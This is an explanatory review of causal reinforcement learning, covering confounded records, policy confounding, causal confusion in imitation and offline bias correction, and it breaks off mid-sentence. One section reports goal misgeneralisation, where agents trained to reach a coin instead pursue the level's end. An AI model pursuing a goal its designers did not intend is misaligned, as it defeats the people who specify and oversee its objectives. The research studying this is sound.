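# Causal reasoning and the robustness, generalisation and interpretability of reinforcement learning agents

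## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to reason causally?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. It has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, and engineers use it in robotics and recommender systems. However, agents often fail when their surroundings change slightly, and it is hard to work out why they act as they do. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) mentions a multi-agent game in which a well-trained agent struggled as soon as its opponent slightly changed strategy.

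Causal reinforcement learning tries to fix these weaknesses by using knowledge of cause and effect. An agent with this knowledge can predict what would happen if someone changed something, not just what usually occurs together. Deng and colleagues use the term for any approach that adds assumptions or prior knowledge about the mechanisms linking actions to their consequences. This broad definition covers methods that share little except a vocabulary, which comes mostly from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal inference.

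### A clinic as a learning problem

In a simple example, patients with the same disease arrive at a clinic one after another, and a program, the agent, decides whether to give each of them a certain treatment. The *state* is what the agent observes before it acts, which here is only the shared diagnosis. The *action* is to treat or not to treat. The *reward* is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes, such as "treat everyone". The *value* of a policy is the reward the agent can expect from following it, which here is the share of patients who recover. *Regret* is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy.

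Most reinforcement learning problems run over many steps. Each action affects the next state, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of future rewards, usually with a discount factor below 1 so that later rewards count for less. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and the reward depend on the past only through the present state and action (the Markov property). The clinic example has only one step, which is enough to show the difficulty.

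The agent can learn in two ways. In online learning it treats patients itself and sees how they fare. In learning from records it receives a fixed file of what somebody else did and may not try anything of its own. Suppose the file comes from the clinic's doctors. Half of the patients are severe cases and half are mild. The doctors can tell which is which by looking at the patient, but they do not write it down, and they treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Per thousand patients, the results are these:

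| Patients | Number | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 450 | 225 | 0.5 |
| Severe, untreated | 50 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Mild, treated | 50 | 45 | 0.9 |
| Mild, untreated | 450 | 315 | 0.7 |

The file has no column for severity. It shows 270 recoveries among 500 treated patients, a rate of 0.54, and 330 among 500 untreated patients, a rate of 0.66. An agent comparing these rates would conclude that the clinic should treat no one. Yet the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.2 in both severe and mild cases. Treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 0.7 and treating no one a rate of 0.5, so the agent's regret would be 0.2 per patient. It would also do worse than the doctors, who reach 0.6.

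### Two formulas for the same reward

A *structural causal model* makes the difference between these pairs of numbers exact. As Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define it, the model has a set of variables of interest, a set of background variables for everything outside the model, a probability distribution over the background, and one function per variable of interest that gives its value from its direct causes and from its share of the background. For the clinic, with N₁, N₂ and N₃ as independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the functions are:

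- Severity U: severe if N₁ < 0.5, otherwise mild.
- Action A: treat if N₂ < 0.9 in a severe case, or if N₂ < 0.1 in a mild one.
- Reward R: 1 if N₃ is below the recovery rate for that severity and that action, otherwise 0.

Each line is a *mechanism*, the part of the model that sets one variable. The *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Here the arrows run from severity to treatment and recovery, and from treatment to recovery. Severity is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) uses "confounder" only for unobserved common causes when discussing graphs, but for anything that affects both treatment and outcome when discussing statistical estimation. Whether a cause is unobserved also depends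 on the observer, since the clinic's doctors see severity but the agent does not.

The graph contains far less information than the model. It leaves out the numbers and doesn't show whether an effect is helpful or harmful, so the same three arrows would fit a treatment that harms everyone. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because an arrow only allows for an influence, while a missing arrow rules one out. A graph may come from expert knowledge, from a standard template such as the Markov decision process, or from an algorithm that looks for patterns that a causal structure leaves in data.

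An *intervention*, written do(A = a), sets a variable from outside and cuts its link to its usual causes. In the clinic, do(A = treat) replaces the second line of the model with "treat" and leaves the severity and recovery lines unchanged. A policy is also a milder kind of intervention, since it replaces the doctors' rule with the agent's rule.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected reward in state s under observation and under intervention like this, with u running over the values of the hidden cause:

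E[R | s, a] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s)

The recovery rates inside the two sums are identical. Only the weights differ. Among the treated patients in the file, 450 of 500 are severe, so observation gives the severe cases a weight of 0.9:

E[R | s, treat] = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54

Among the untreated, 50 of 500 are severe:

E[R | s, no treatment] = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66

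If somebody sets the treatment from outside, the choice carries no information about severity, and the weights go back to the share of severe cases among all patients, which is one half:

E[R | s, do(treat)] = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7

E[R | s, do(no treatment)] = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5

The usual methods for learning from records assume no unmeasured confounder, meaning that nothing missing from the records affected both the actions and the rewards. Under that assumption the two formulas agree. The clinic's records violate it because the doctors didn't write down severity. If they had, an analyst could have computed the interventional formula from the records by taking the recovery rate within each severity group and weighting the groups by their size.

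The distortion can be much worse than in this clinic. Bareinboim and colleagues describe one where doctors give the better of two treatments only to the oldest fifth of patients, who do not recover with either treatment. The better treatment therefore has a recorded recovery rate of zero. With one choice of parameters, the worse treatment has a recorded rate of 25%, but if all patients received the same treatment, 40% would recover with the better one and 20% with the worse.

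The same mistake can occur in problems with many steps. In another of their examples, a shop manager looks at the stock each day, decides whether to reorder, and then either makes a profit or does not. Unrecorded operating errors affect both the decision and the profit. In the records, the chance of a profit is 0.1 whatever the stock or decision, so ordering appears to make no difference. When an agent places the orders itself, one simple rule makes a profit on 82% of days and the opposite rule on 18%. At a discount factor of 0.9, the better rule has a value of 8.2, against 1 for the manager. The Markov property holds both in the manager's records and in the agent's own experience, so checking for it would not have revealed the problem.

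### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl's hierarchy sorts questions about an environment into three levels. *Seeing* covers what an observation implies about something else, such as how often treated patients recovered. The answer, 0.54, is an association. Zeng and colleagues loosely define even this as a causal effect, which is the confusion the hierarchy is meant to prevent. *Doing* covers interventions, such as how many patients would recover if the clinic treated everyone. *Imagining* covers *counterfactuals*, statements about what would have happened in a particular past case had something been different.

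A counterfactual is harder to compute than the other two. An example is whether a patient with a mild case, who went untreated and did not recover, would have recovered with treatment. Deng and colleagues give the standard procedure in three steps. The first, abduction, uses the facts of the case to narrow down the background. Untreated mild cases recover when N₃ is below 0.7, so this patient's N₃ must lie between 0.7 and 1. The second step changes the action line to "treat". The third runs the model forward, and the treated patient recovers if N₃ is below 0.9. Given that N₃ lies between 0.7 and 1, the chance of that is 0.2 out of 0.3, or two thirds. This is lower than the 0.9 for treated mild cases in general because the patient's failure to recover was evidence of bad luck. A different set of equations with the same recovery rates can give a different answer, which is a problem when counterfactuals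 are used as explanations.

Knowledge at one level usually does not settle questions at the next. In a second clinic with no severe or mild cases, doctors might assign treatment by coin toss, and the treatment might really be harmful, with a recovery rate of 0.54 against 0.66 without it. This clinic's records would look the same as the first clinic's, with half the patients treated and the same two recovery rates. More data of this kind could not distinguish the clinics, even though the right policy for one is wrong for the other. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for every Markov decision process in which hidden causes may be at work, there is another that fits the same graph and produces the same recorded transitions and rewards but responds differently to interventions. Records can still narrow an effect to a range, and added assumptions can sometimes determine it exactly.

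Conversely, an agent that has learned by experiment that treatment gives 0.7 and no treatment 0.5 has learned nothing about how the doctors choose, so it could not predict what their file looks like. This matters when agents try to learn from one another's experience.

Bareinboim and colleagues map the hierarchy directly onto the two ways of learning. They class online learning as doing and off-policy learning, in which the agent studies data from a policy other than its current one, as seeing. This mapping is a little coarse. An agent that reuses its own stored actions is learning off-policy, but it chose those actions based on things it had observed, so no hidden judgement of severity influenced them. The danger arises when the data come from someone else's choices and that person knew something that was not recorded.

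### Changed environments as interventions

The same machinery gives a way to describe *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later. The joint distribution of the clinic's variables splits into one factor per mechanism:

P(U, A, R) = P(U) · P(A | U) · P(R | A, U)

Suppose the agent moves to a hospital where 80% of patients are severe. Only P(U) changes, and the other two factors carry over. A model built from these factors can use the recovery rates it already has to predict that treating everyone there will give a recovery rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, and treating no one 0.38. If a model had stored only the association between treatment and recovery, both of its numbers would be out of date, because the new hospital's records show recovery rates of about 0.51 for treated patients and 0.58 for untreated ones, even though neither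 the drug nor the doctors' habits have changed.

A change in the doctors' habits makes the stored association fail more badly. If the doctors start treating half of their patients at random, only P(A | U) changes, but the recorded rates go from 0.54 and 0.66 to 0.7 and 0.5, which reverses their ranking. The stored association is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it predicts well in training but does not reflect the effect the agent needs to know. It depended on how the doctors chose whom to treat, which is separate from how the drug works, so it failed when their habits changed.

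Deng and colleagues make the same point with an example about sailors, fruit, vitamin C and scurvy. If the sailors' fruit consumption changes, a causally factorised model needs only one factor refitted, whereas a model factorised in another order may need all of them refitted. They classify the shifts that matter in reinforcement learning by which variable has, in effect, been intervened on. It may be an irrelevant variable such as background colour, a physical property such as an object's mass, the goal, or the way the environment assigns reward.

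Two assumptions support this picture. One is that mechanisms are independent modules, so changing one does not change the others. The other, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, is that small changes in the data usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. No theorem guarantees that either is true of the world. A real second hospital would probably have sicker patients, different doctors and newer equipment all at once, and the agent would then have to refit nearly everything.

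Some shifts cannot be described as interventions, because an intervention replaces the equation of a variable that is already in the model. If the new hospital offers a second drug, or if its patients have a complication that never occurred at the first hospital, the model has no equation to replace. It needs a new variable and new arrows.

Selection of cases is another misfit. Deng and colleagues give the example of researchers who judge a drug by the patients of one hospital, who may differ from the population in wealth or place of residence. Selection can also depend on the outcome. Suppose the clinic's register keeps every patient who failed to recover but loses touch with half of those who did. The recovery rate of treated mild cases in the register falls from 0.9 to about 0.82, and every other recovery rate falls too. No mechanism has changed and nobody has intervened; the rates fall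 because the register contains a different set of people. An analyst can add a variable for "appears in the register", but then looks only at cases where that variable has a certain value, which is seeing rather than doing.

Selection bias gets little attention in reinforcement learning because agents are usually trained and tested in the same environment, but the algorithm itself can introduce it. Deng and colleagues cite hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at whatever the agent happened to reach. The relabelled goals are not a representative sample of the goals the agent will have to pursue, so the agent can overrate the decisions that led to the failures.

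### Three properties to measure separately

Papers on causal reinforcement learning tend to promise robustness, generalisation and interpretability together, but an agent can have any one of these properties without the others.

*Robustness* is how little performance falls under a stated kind of distribution shift. *Generalisation* is performance in environments or tasks that were not in training. When the agent moves to the hospital with 80% severe cases, "treat everyone" falls from 0.7 to 0.58 and "treat no one" falls from 0.5 to 0.38. Both lose 0.12, so they are equally robust, but "treat everyone" generalises far better. A policy that performed equally badly everywhere would be perfectly robust. A claim of robustness therefore means little without the type of shift and the initial performance. Tests of generalisation need to specify whether the agent gets further training in the new environment.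 It gets none in the zero-shot setting and some in transfer learning, which is easier, so success in transfer learning is no evidence of zero-shot generalisation. Deng and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning results can vary widely with the random seed alone, even in an unchanged environment. An experiment with one or two runs per method may therefore be measuring variation between seeds.

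*Interpretability* is how well a person can work out why an agent acts as it does and what it will do next. It should be tested with people, for example by asking them to predict the agent's next action. Reward does not measure it. The policy "treat no one" is easy to understand but is the worst policy in the clinic, and a large neural network might do well in both hospitals even if the staff cannot explain its choices.

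### The case for causal agents

Bareinboim and colleagues make the most ambitious version of this argument. They write that reinforcement learning systems are brittle and opaque and need a lot of data, and that more data and computing power will not fully solve these problems because the field has no explicit language for the mechanisms that generate an agent's experience. Any agent's environment is some structural causal model, whether or not its designers write it down. A standard Markov decision process describes the environment at only one level of the causal hierarchy, so it cannot express the difference between the doctors' file and the agent's own trials. The researchers propose giving the agent a causal graph or similar knowledge, and labelling each batch of data with how it was generated.

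The surveys explain how causal reasoning could lead to each of the three benefits. For robustness, da Costa Cunha and colleagues argue that a policy which relies only on the causes of reward is "inherently robust" to distribution shift. Their example is a self-driving car that trains in sunny California and comes to associate a blue sky with safety. A car that relied only on what makes driving safe would not be affected by the lack of blue sky elsewhere. The argument holds for shifts that disturb the spurious association, but "inherently" is too strong because a shift can also change the causal mechanism. If the clinic receives a bad batch of the drug, the mechanism from treatment to recovery changes, and a policy that relies on it performs worse.

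In Deng and colleagues' account, an agent generalises by reusing mechanisms that have not changed, as in the move to the second hospital. How much this helps depends on how many mechanisms stay the same and on whether the agent can tell which have changed.

Interpretability depends on the upper levels of the hierarchy. People explain things with "because" and "if only", and a causal model can be used to answer questions about what caused an outcome and what would have happened otherwise. Zeng and colleagues say that causality lets one characterise the agent's world and so potentially helps people interpret how the agent interacts with it. However, a causal model of the clinic gives the likely result of treating a patient, not the reason a particular neural network chose to treat, unless the network used the model to choose.

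Deng and colleagues, who are proponents of causal reinforcement learning, write that causal inference is no panacea and depends on the quality of its assumptions. Many of the methods need an accurate causal graph. When the raw input consists of images or text, the causal variables themselves may be unknown, and finding them takes further assumptions. Learning a causal model can also be harder than learning a good policy directly, which would cancel out the data saved by using the model. Most methods that aim at generalisation need data from several environments or the ability to intervene on the environment's components.

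That last requirement makes results harder to interpret, because it combines things that might each help on their own. Bareinboim and colleagues call causal knowledge generally indispensable for finding the best policy in an unknown environment. But they count knowing whether the data came from watching or from acting as causal knowledge, and their own catalogue of tasks lists no structural assumptions for online learning. An agent that treats the clinic's patients at random will arrive at 0.7 and 0.5 without a graph, because its experience contains interventions. An analyst who has the severity column and the three-arrow graph can get the same two numbers without treating anybody, because the graph gives a reason to adjust for severity. A hospital manager who has never seen a causal graph, but who knows that doctors save the treatment for bad cases, would at least refuse to act on 0.54 and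 0.66. When a causal agent beats an ordinary one in an experiment, the result is evidence for the value of whatever the ordinary agent lacked, whether that was interventions, a graph or knowledge of how treatment was assigned, and it may have lacked more than one of these.

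## Why does an agent that learns by acting still pick up misleading correlations?

An agent that acts for itself seems to avoid the trap in the clinic's file. It decides who gets the treatment, so its experience consists of interventions, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks causal already. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, turn this objection into a theorem. If the learner observes every cause of the actions in its data, then for any observation x, action a and outcome Y,

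P(Y | x, a) = P(Y | x, do(a))

and the agent can treat the frequencies it has seen as effects. An online agent meets the condition because only its inputs and random noise influence a program's choices, and the learner has access to the same inputs.

The clinic's file does not meet the condition, because the doctors acted on severity but did not record it. *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025), the published version of the paper, states the condition as a practical test of whether the learner itself could carry out the policy that produced the data.

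By acting, an agent can learn the effects of its actions in the situations it meets. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) makes the narrower claim that an agent learning from its current policy estimates the effects of the interventions specified by that policy. The agent may still not know which of the features it observes matter, or what would happen in states its policy no longer visits.

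Suppose the clinic gets a second drug that helps severe cases and harms mild ones, and the nurses always seat severe cases in a blue waiting room. The agent observes the room and the severity, and tries the drug at random. It correctly learns that the drug helps severe patients in the blue room. But "give it in the blue room" and "give it to severe cases" fit its data equally well, because it has intervened on the drug but never on the seating. If it settles on the first rule and the nurses swap the rooms, it will give the drug to mild cases and withhold it from severe ones.

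Schulte and Poupart accept that a causal graph can help an online agent here by showing which variables it can ignore. To test how much this knowledge helps, da Costa Cunha and colleagues split the state into core and misleading features and trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that learns from the current policy's experience. The standard version failed badly when the misleading features became noise at test time. A version that received only the core features closed 99.8% to 100% of the gap. However, the designers selected the core features, so the experiment does not show that an agent could identify them itself.

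### The Frozen T-Maze

In the waiting-room example the nurses create the correlation, but an agent can also create one itself. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding* and demonstrate it in a small grid world, the Frozen T-Maze.

The agent starts at the left and sees a green or purple signal. It must travel to the right and enter the goal of the same colour, which gives a reward of +1, while the other goal gives −1. Each step gives −0.1, so shorter routes lose less reward. The agent always sees its location, but it sees the signal only at the start and has to remember it.

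Early in training the agent wanders, so it cannot infer the signal from its location and must remember it to choose the right goal. Later it settles on one short route for each colour, an upper path after a green signal and a lower path after a purple one. The paths do not overlap, so from the first step onwards, being on the upper path means that the signal was green. The agent can then forget the signal and choose its goal from its location alone. This works as long as it stays on its usual paths.

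Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and then tested them in a maze where a patch of ice in the middle makes the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one or the reverse. The signal and the goals work as before, and an agent could have taken the same zigzag route in the original maze. At first the return (the total reward per episode) rose in both mazes, but once the agents had settled on their routes, the return fell in the icy maze. An agent that had seen green and slid to the lower path headed for the purple goal.

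To check the explanation, the researchers swapped the signal in the agent's memory and measured how much its action probabilities changed at each location. Before training, the swap made almost no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it changed them a great deal near the goals. By 100,000 steps, it had an effect only at the starting location. The agents had learned to use the signal near the goals and then stopped using it there.

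The formal account concerns what the agent keeps from its observations. A *representation* Φ keeps some of the variables in a state s and drops the rest. It is *Markov* if the variables it keeps are enough to predict the reward and the next representation for every state and action. In the maze, the smallest Markov representation consists of the signal and the current location. A representation is *π-Markov*, or sufficient only under the current policy π, if it meets the same requirement for the states that π visits and the actions that π takes in them:

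R(s, a) = R^π(Φ(s), a)

P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

Here s′ is the next state, and the superscript π marks quantities computed only from states that the policy visits. Under the best policy, location alone is π-Markov from the second step on. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a π-Markov representation has fewer variables than the smallest Markov representation, the policy has confounded it. This means that for some state and action, observing Φ(s) gives a different prediction from setting it from outside. An agent that reaches the green goal under its usual policy always earns +1, but an agent that somebody places there earns +1 or −1 depending on the signal.

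This is consistent with Schulte and Poupart's theorem, which is about setting the action, given everything that influenced it. In the maze, nothing is hidden from the learner. The correlation arises because the policy made the first move depend on the signal, so every later location carries information about the signal.

An agent can rely on a variable that has nothing to do with the task. If it always takes the same route from the same starting point, it can infer its position from a clock and choose its moves accordingly. Suau and colleagues cite earlier studies in which video-game agents relied on the timer or on background clouds that happened to track their progress.

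Broader experience removed the problem in most of the tests. The researchers compared PPO with a deep Q-network (DQN), which stores past experience in a buffer and keeps learning from it. With a buffer of 100,000 steps, DQN performed optimally in both versions of the Frozen T-Maze and of two other grid worlds. With a buffer of 10,000 steps, which soon held only recent and very similar routes, DQN also began to fail on the ice, unless it kept taking a random action 10% of the time. PPO succeeded in the maze when random moves replaced 20% of its actions, but in one of the other grid worlds such noise was not enough. Old data from other policies can mislead a learner when someone else recorded them, but here they protected the agent because they came from its own earlier exploration.

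No agent in these experiments had a causal graph. A designer who has one could choose the representation in advance. Xu, Maasch and Gan, in *Integrating Causal DAGs in Deep RL*, give a procedure that builds a provably minimal Markov representation from a temporal causal graph.

### Why the advantage function weakens the effect

PPO is one of the policy gradient methods, which make an action more or less likely in proportion to a score. The score can be the Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the return the agent expects after taking action a in state s. Most implementations instead use the *advantage*, which is the Q-value minus V(s), the average return the agent expects in that state. The advantage is normally used because it makes the updates less noisy, but *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) shows that it also counteracts policy confounding.

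If the agent's representation lumps several states together, V is an average over all of them. Suau proves that the advantage can then be written as

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

where P(s, a | Φ(s)) is how often this state and action occur among all the cases that look the same to the agent, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other cases. The first factor shrinks the score of common cases and leaves that of rare ones almost intact.

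His worked example is a corridor with locations 0 to 6. A key lies near one end and a door is at the other, next to location 6. Reaching the door with the key earns 1 and reaching it without the key earns nothing. The agent starts at location 2, fetches the key and walks to the door, so it nearly always has the key by the time it gets to location 6. Suppose its representation contains only the location. These are the scores for moving right, through the door, from location 6:

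| Chance of taking the best action | Share of visits with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The Q-values of these two moves are 1 and 0 in every row. Training on Q-values therefore fully reinforces the habit "at location 6, move right" each time the agent arrives with the key, but does nothing to discourage it when the agent arrives without the key. Training on the advantage reinforces the habit less as it forms, almost to zero, and strongly discourages it when the agent makes the move without the key. This correction still depends on the rare case occurring in the data, and under the policy in the last row the agent reaches location 6 without the key in at most about one visit in a thousand.

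Suau trained agents in this corridor, the Frozen T-Maze and a third grid world, with ten random seeds each. He used PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method. Agents trained on the advantage did well in the original environments and in versions that forced them off their usual routes, while agents trained on Q-values did well only in the originals. After 100,000 steps in the maze, the Q-value agents ignored the signal everywhere except at the start, while the advantage agents used it throughout.

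Yet the PPO agents that failed in the 2023 experiments had also used advantages. Suau argues that they failed because most PPO software rescales the advantages within each batch of data, which undoes the shrinking of common cases. When he turned the rescaling on in the corridor, the agents failed again. Larger batches also helped agents trained on Q-values in two of the environments, but made little difference in the maze.

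The experiments leave some doubt about the mechanism. In the maze, the advantage agents also kept using a variety of routes while the Q-value agents settled on one route per signal, so part of the benefit may have come from broader experience rather than directly from the reweighting. The proof assumes that the agent estimates Q-values from complete episodes rather than with a network that shares the same flawed representation. Suau notes that researchers designed all three environments to expose policy confounding, and he draws no conclusions about complex environments.

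### Causal confusion in imitation learning

An imitator learns from what an expert did and may never act during training. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving such a network more information can make it worse at driving or playing games.

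"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees only the road, and the other also sees the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking almost perfectly. When it drives the car itself, it does not brake for pedestrians, because the light stays off until somebody brakes.

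Schulte and Poupart point out that this can happen even when the imitator sees everything the driver saw, the condition that made online learning safe. Their theorem covers the effects of an action, but an imitator has to work out what causes it. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is close to 1. If somebody switched the light on by hand, the driver would brake no more often than usual, so P(brake | do(light on)) equals P(brake).

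de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. Experts often repeat an action, so the previous one is a good predictor of the next. With this extra input, imitators needed many more demonstrations to reach the same performance or never reached it. In the game Pong they predicted held-out expert actions better than imitators without it, and still scored worse when they played.

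The paper also reprints results from an earlier driving study, in which a network that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not. But when driving, it covered a shorter distance (145 against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the difference in distance is more convincing.

To fix this, the researchers trained one network to act on any subset of the inputs, then found the right subset by letting the network act in the environment or by asking the expert about selected states. On the control tasks, a few tens of trial episodes brought performance close to that of imitators without the extra input. A more elaborate method of guessing the causal graph beforehand added little, and the researchers attribute the improvement mainly to the interventions.

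Spencer and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, disputed the diagnosis and blamed feedback instead. An imitator's actions change what it sees next, and inputs that predict the expert well can make its errors compound. Spencer and colleagues proposed to measure the resulting distribution shift and correct for it directly, without looking for causes, but they granted that an unobserved confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data. That problem is separate from causal confusion, where the agent can observe the misleading input, as Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) also stress in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*.

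Later remedies differ mainly in the extra information they use. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the knowledge that the previous action is the source of the misleading correlation, so it needs no trials in the environment. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find which inputs to mask, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked.

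Misleading correlations can come from the way a teacher arranged the scene, as well as from the expert's own past actions. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup always stands beside a bowl, and the robot learns to find the cup by looking for the bowl. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a test in which a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls usually appeared with a white background. Against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally when it should have pulled vertically, and it succeeded 44% of the time. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible for the error and rebalanced the data, it succeeded 84% of the time.

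More data of the same kind may not help. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour et al., 2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which a program learned the reward itself from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. The program picked up misleading features even with many comparisons.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where no amount of data can help. A large robot model proposes an action, a human operator sometimes overrides it, and a small add-on network learns the difference between the two actions. If the model proposes turning a joint to 28 degrees and the operator turns it to 30, the add-on should learn to output 2. But if the add-on also receives the 28 as an input, it can subtract that number exactly, and it then has to predict the operator's 30 from the camera images and the robot's state. The researchers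 prove that this is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, which is too hard for a small network with few examples.

They solve this by withholding the proposed action. With two hours of human corrections, the success rate for inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10% to 53.3%, although this measures the benefit of the whole method, not of withholding the action alone. They conclude that causal confusion remains a hazard because each known case has needed either its own fix or the burdensome step of asking the expert again during training.

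### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also learn from its own actions, explore widely and still pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied such cases in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In the paper's best-known experiment, agents earned a reward for reaching a coin in a platform game, and during training the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still made their way skilfully to the end and often went past the coin.

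Suau and colleagues contrast the coin game, where the experimenters planted the correlation, with their own Frozen T-Maze, where the agent's policy produced it. Their later experiments show that an agent can acquire a misleading habit even if nobody has built a misleading feature into its training.

The two cases also need different remedies. An agent that explores the T-Maze enough will eventually take the upper path after a purple signal and can learn from the result. In the coin game, no action moves the coin, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward however much the agent explores. The designers would have to vary the coin's position during training or tell the agent which goal earns the reward.

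## What can an agent learn from records when a hidden cause affected the recorded actions?

An agent that is not allowed to act has to learn from records of what someone else did. If that person's choices depended on something unrecorded, more records do not correct for it. The clinic's recovery rates of 0.54 for treated patients and 0.66 for untreated ones came from a thousand patients. With a million patients, the random error would be smaller, but the rates would be the same because the treated patients would still be mostly severe cases.

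Ordinary off-policy algorithms inherit this bias. Q-learning, for example, moves its estimate of the Q-value Q(s, a) after each recorded step towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the recorded reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. With enough records, the reward part of the estimate settles on E[R | s, a], the average in the file, when the agent needs E[R | s, do(a)]. In a problem with many steps, an error in one state's value also spreads to the states that lead to it. Importance sampling, which reweights records to resemble those of a new policy, doesn't fix this either. Its weights depend on how often the recorded person chose each action in each recorded state, and severity is not part of the recorded state.

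Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so an agent that learns from past sales may conclude that higher prices sell more tickets. Most research on learning from fixed files deals with a different danger, that the new policy leads the agent into situations the file does not cover. A common remedy is to distrust actions that are rare in the file. That would change nothing in the clinic, where neither choice is rare because the doctors treated exactly half of the patients.

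### Adjusting for a recorded cause

If the file contains the right extra columns, *back-door adjustment* removes the bias. For a set of recorded variables Z, the formula is

P(r | do(a)) = Σ_z P(r | a, z) · P(z)

Adjusting for Z is valid if Z meets Pearl's back-door criterion. Z must contain nothing that the action affects, and it must block every back-door path between action and reward. A back-door path is a chain of arrows that starts with an arrow pointing into the action. Z blocks a path if it contains a variable that passes the association along. A path on which two arrows meet head to head is already blocked, unless Z contains the variable where they meet or one of its effects. In practice, each action must also occur at least sometimes for every value of Z.

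The clinic has one back-door path, from treatment back to severity and on to recovery, so a severity column would be enough to get the correct 0.7 and 0.5. Adjusting for the patient's temperature the day after treatment would be a mistake, because the drug may work partly by lowering the temperature, and comparing only patients with equal temperatures would hide that part of its benefit. Whether adjusting for a column removes or adds bias depends on the causal graph, so the analyst needs to know the graph, or at least the part around the action.

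Often the records contain only a *proxy*, a variable that tracks the hidden cause imperfectly. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues built three simulated one-step problems of this kind. A policy that used the proxy earned more reward than one that ignored it, at every strength of confounding they tested. But the policy that used the proxy also had an extra input, so the gain does not come purely from better causal reasoning.

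Adjusting for a proxy as if it were the hidden cause can leave most of the bias. If a nurse at the clinic notes whether each case looks severe and is right 80% of the time, adjusting for her notes gives rates of about 0.57 with treatment and 0.63 without. These are closer to the truth than the raw rates but still in the wrong order. Proximal causal learning instead uses two proxies, one tied more closely to the action and the other to the outcome, and can recover the exact effect if both carry enough information about the hidden cause.

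An *instrument* is a variable that shifts the action, is unrelated to the hidden cause, and affects the outcome only through the action. Shao's example for ticket sales is the price of fuel, which changes ticket prices but not people's wish to travel. In the clinic, it could be a delivery problem that halves the supply of the drug on some days. The doctors then treat 25% of patients instead of 50%, and the recovery rate falls from 0.6 to 0.55. Dividing the fall in recovery by the fall in treatment gives 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, which is the true effect, even though nobody recorded severity. This result applies to all patients because the drug helps them equally. If it did not, the result would apply only to the patients whose treatment depended on the delivery.

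Shao warns that such methods often need strong assumptions that real data may not satisfy. *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (2022) proposes reweighting or resampling the records before an ordinary deep learning algorithm uses them, but this also depends on an added condition. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because clinics that work very differently can produce the same records.

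### Worst-case bounds

Without such assumptions, the records still limit what the answer can be. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and call the person whose choices are in the file the demonstrator. Let p be the share of cases in state s in which the demonstrator took action a, and let Rₐ be the reward a case would have produced under action a. Splitting the cases by what the demonstrator did gives

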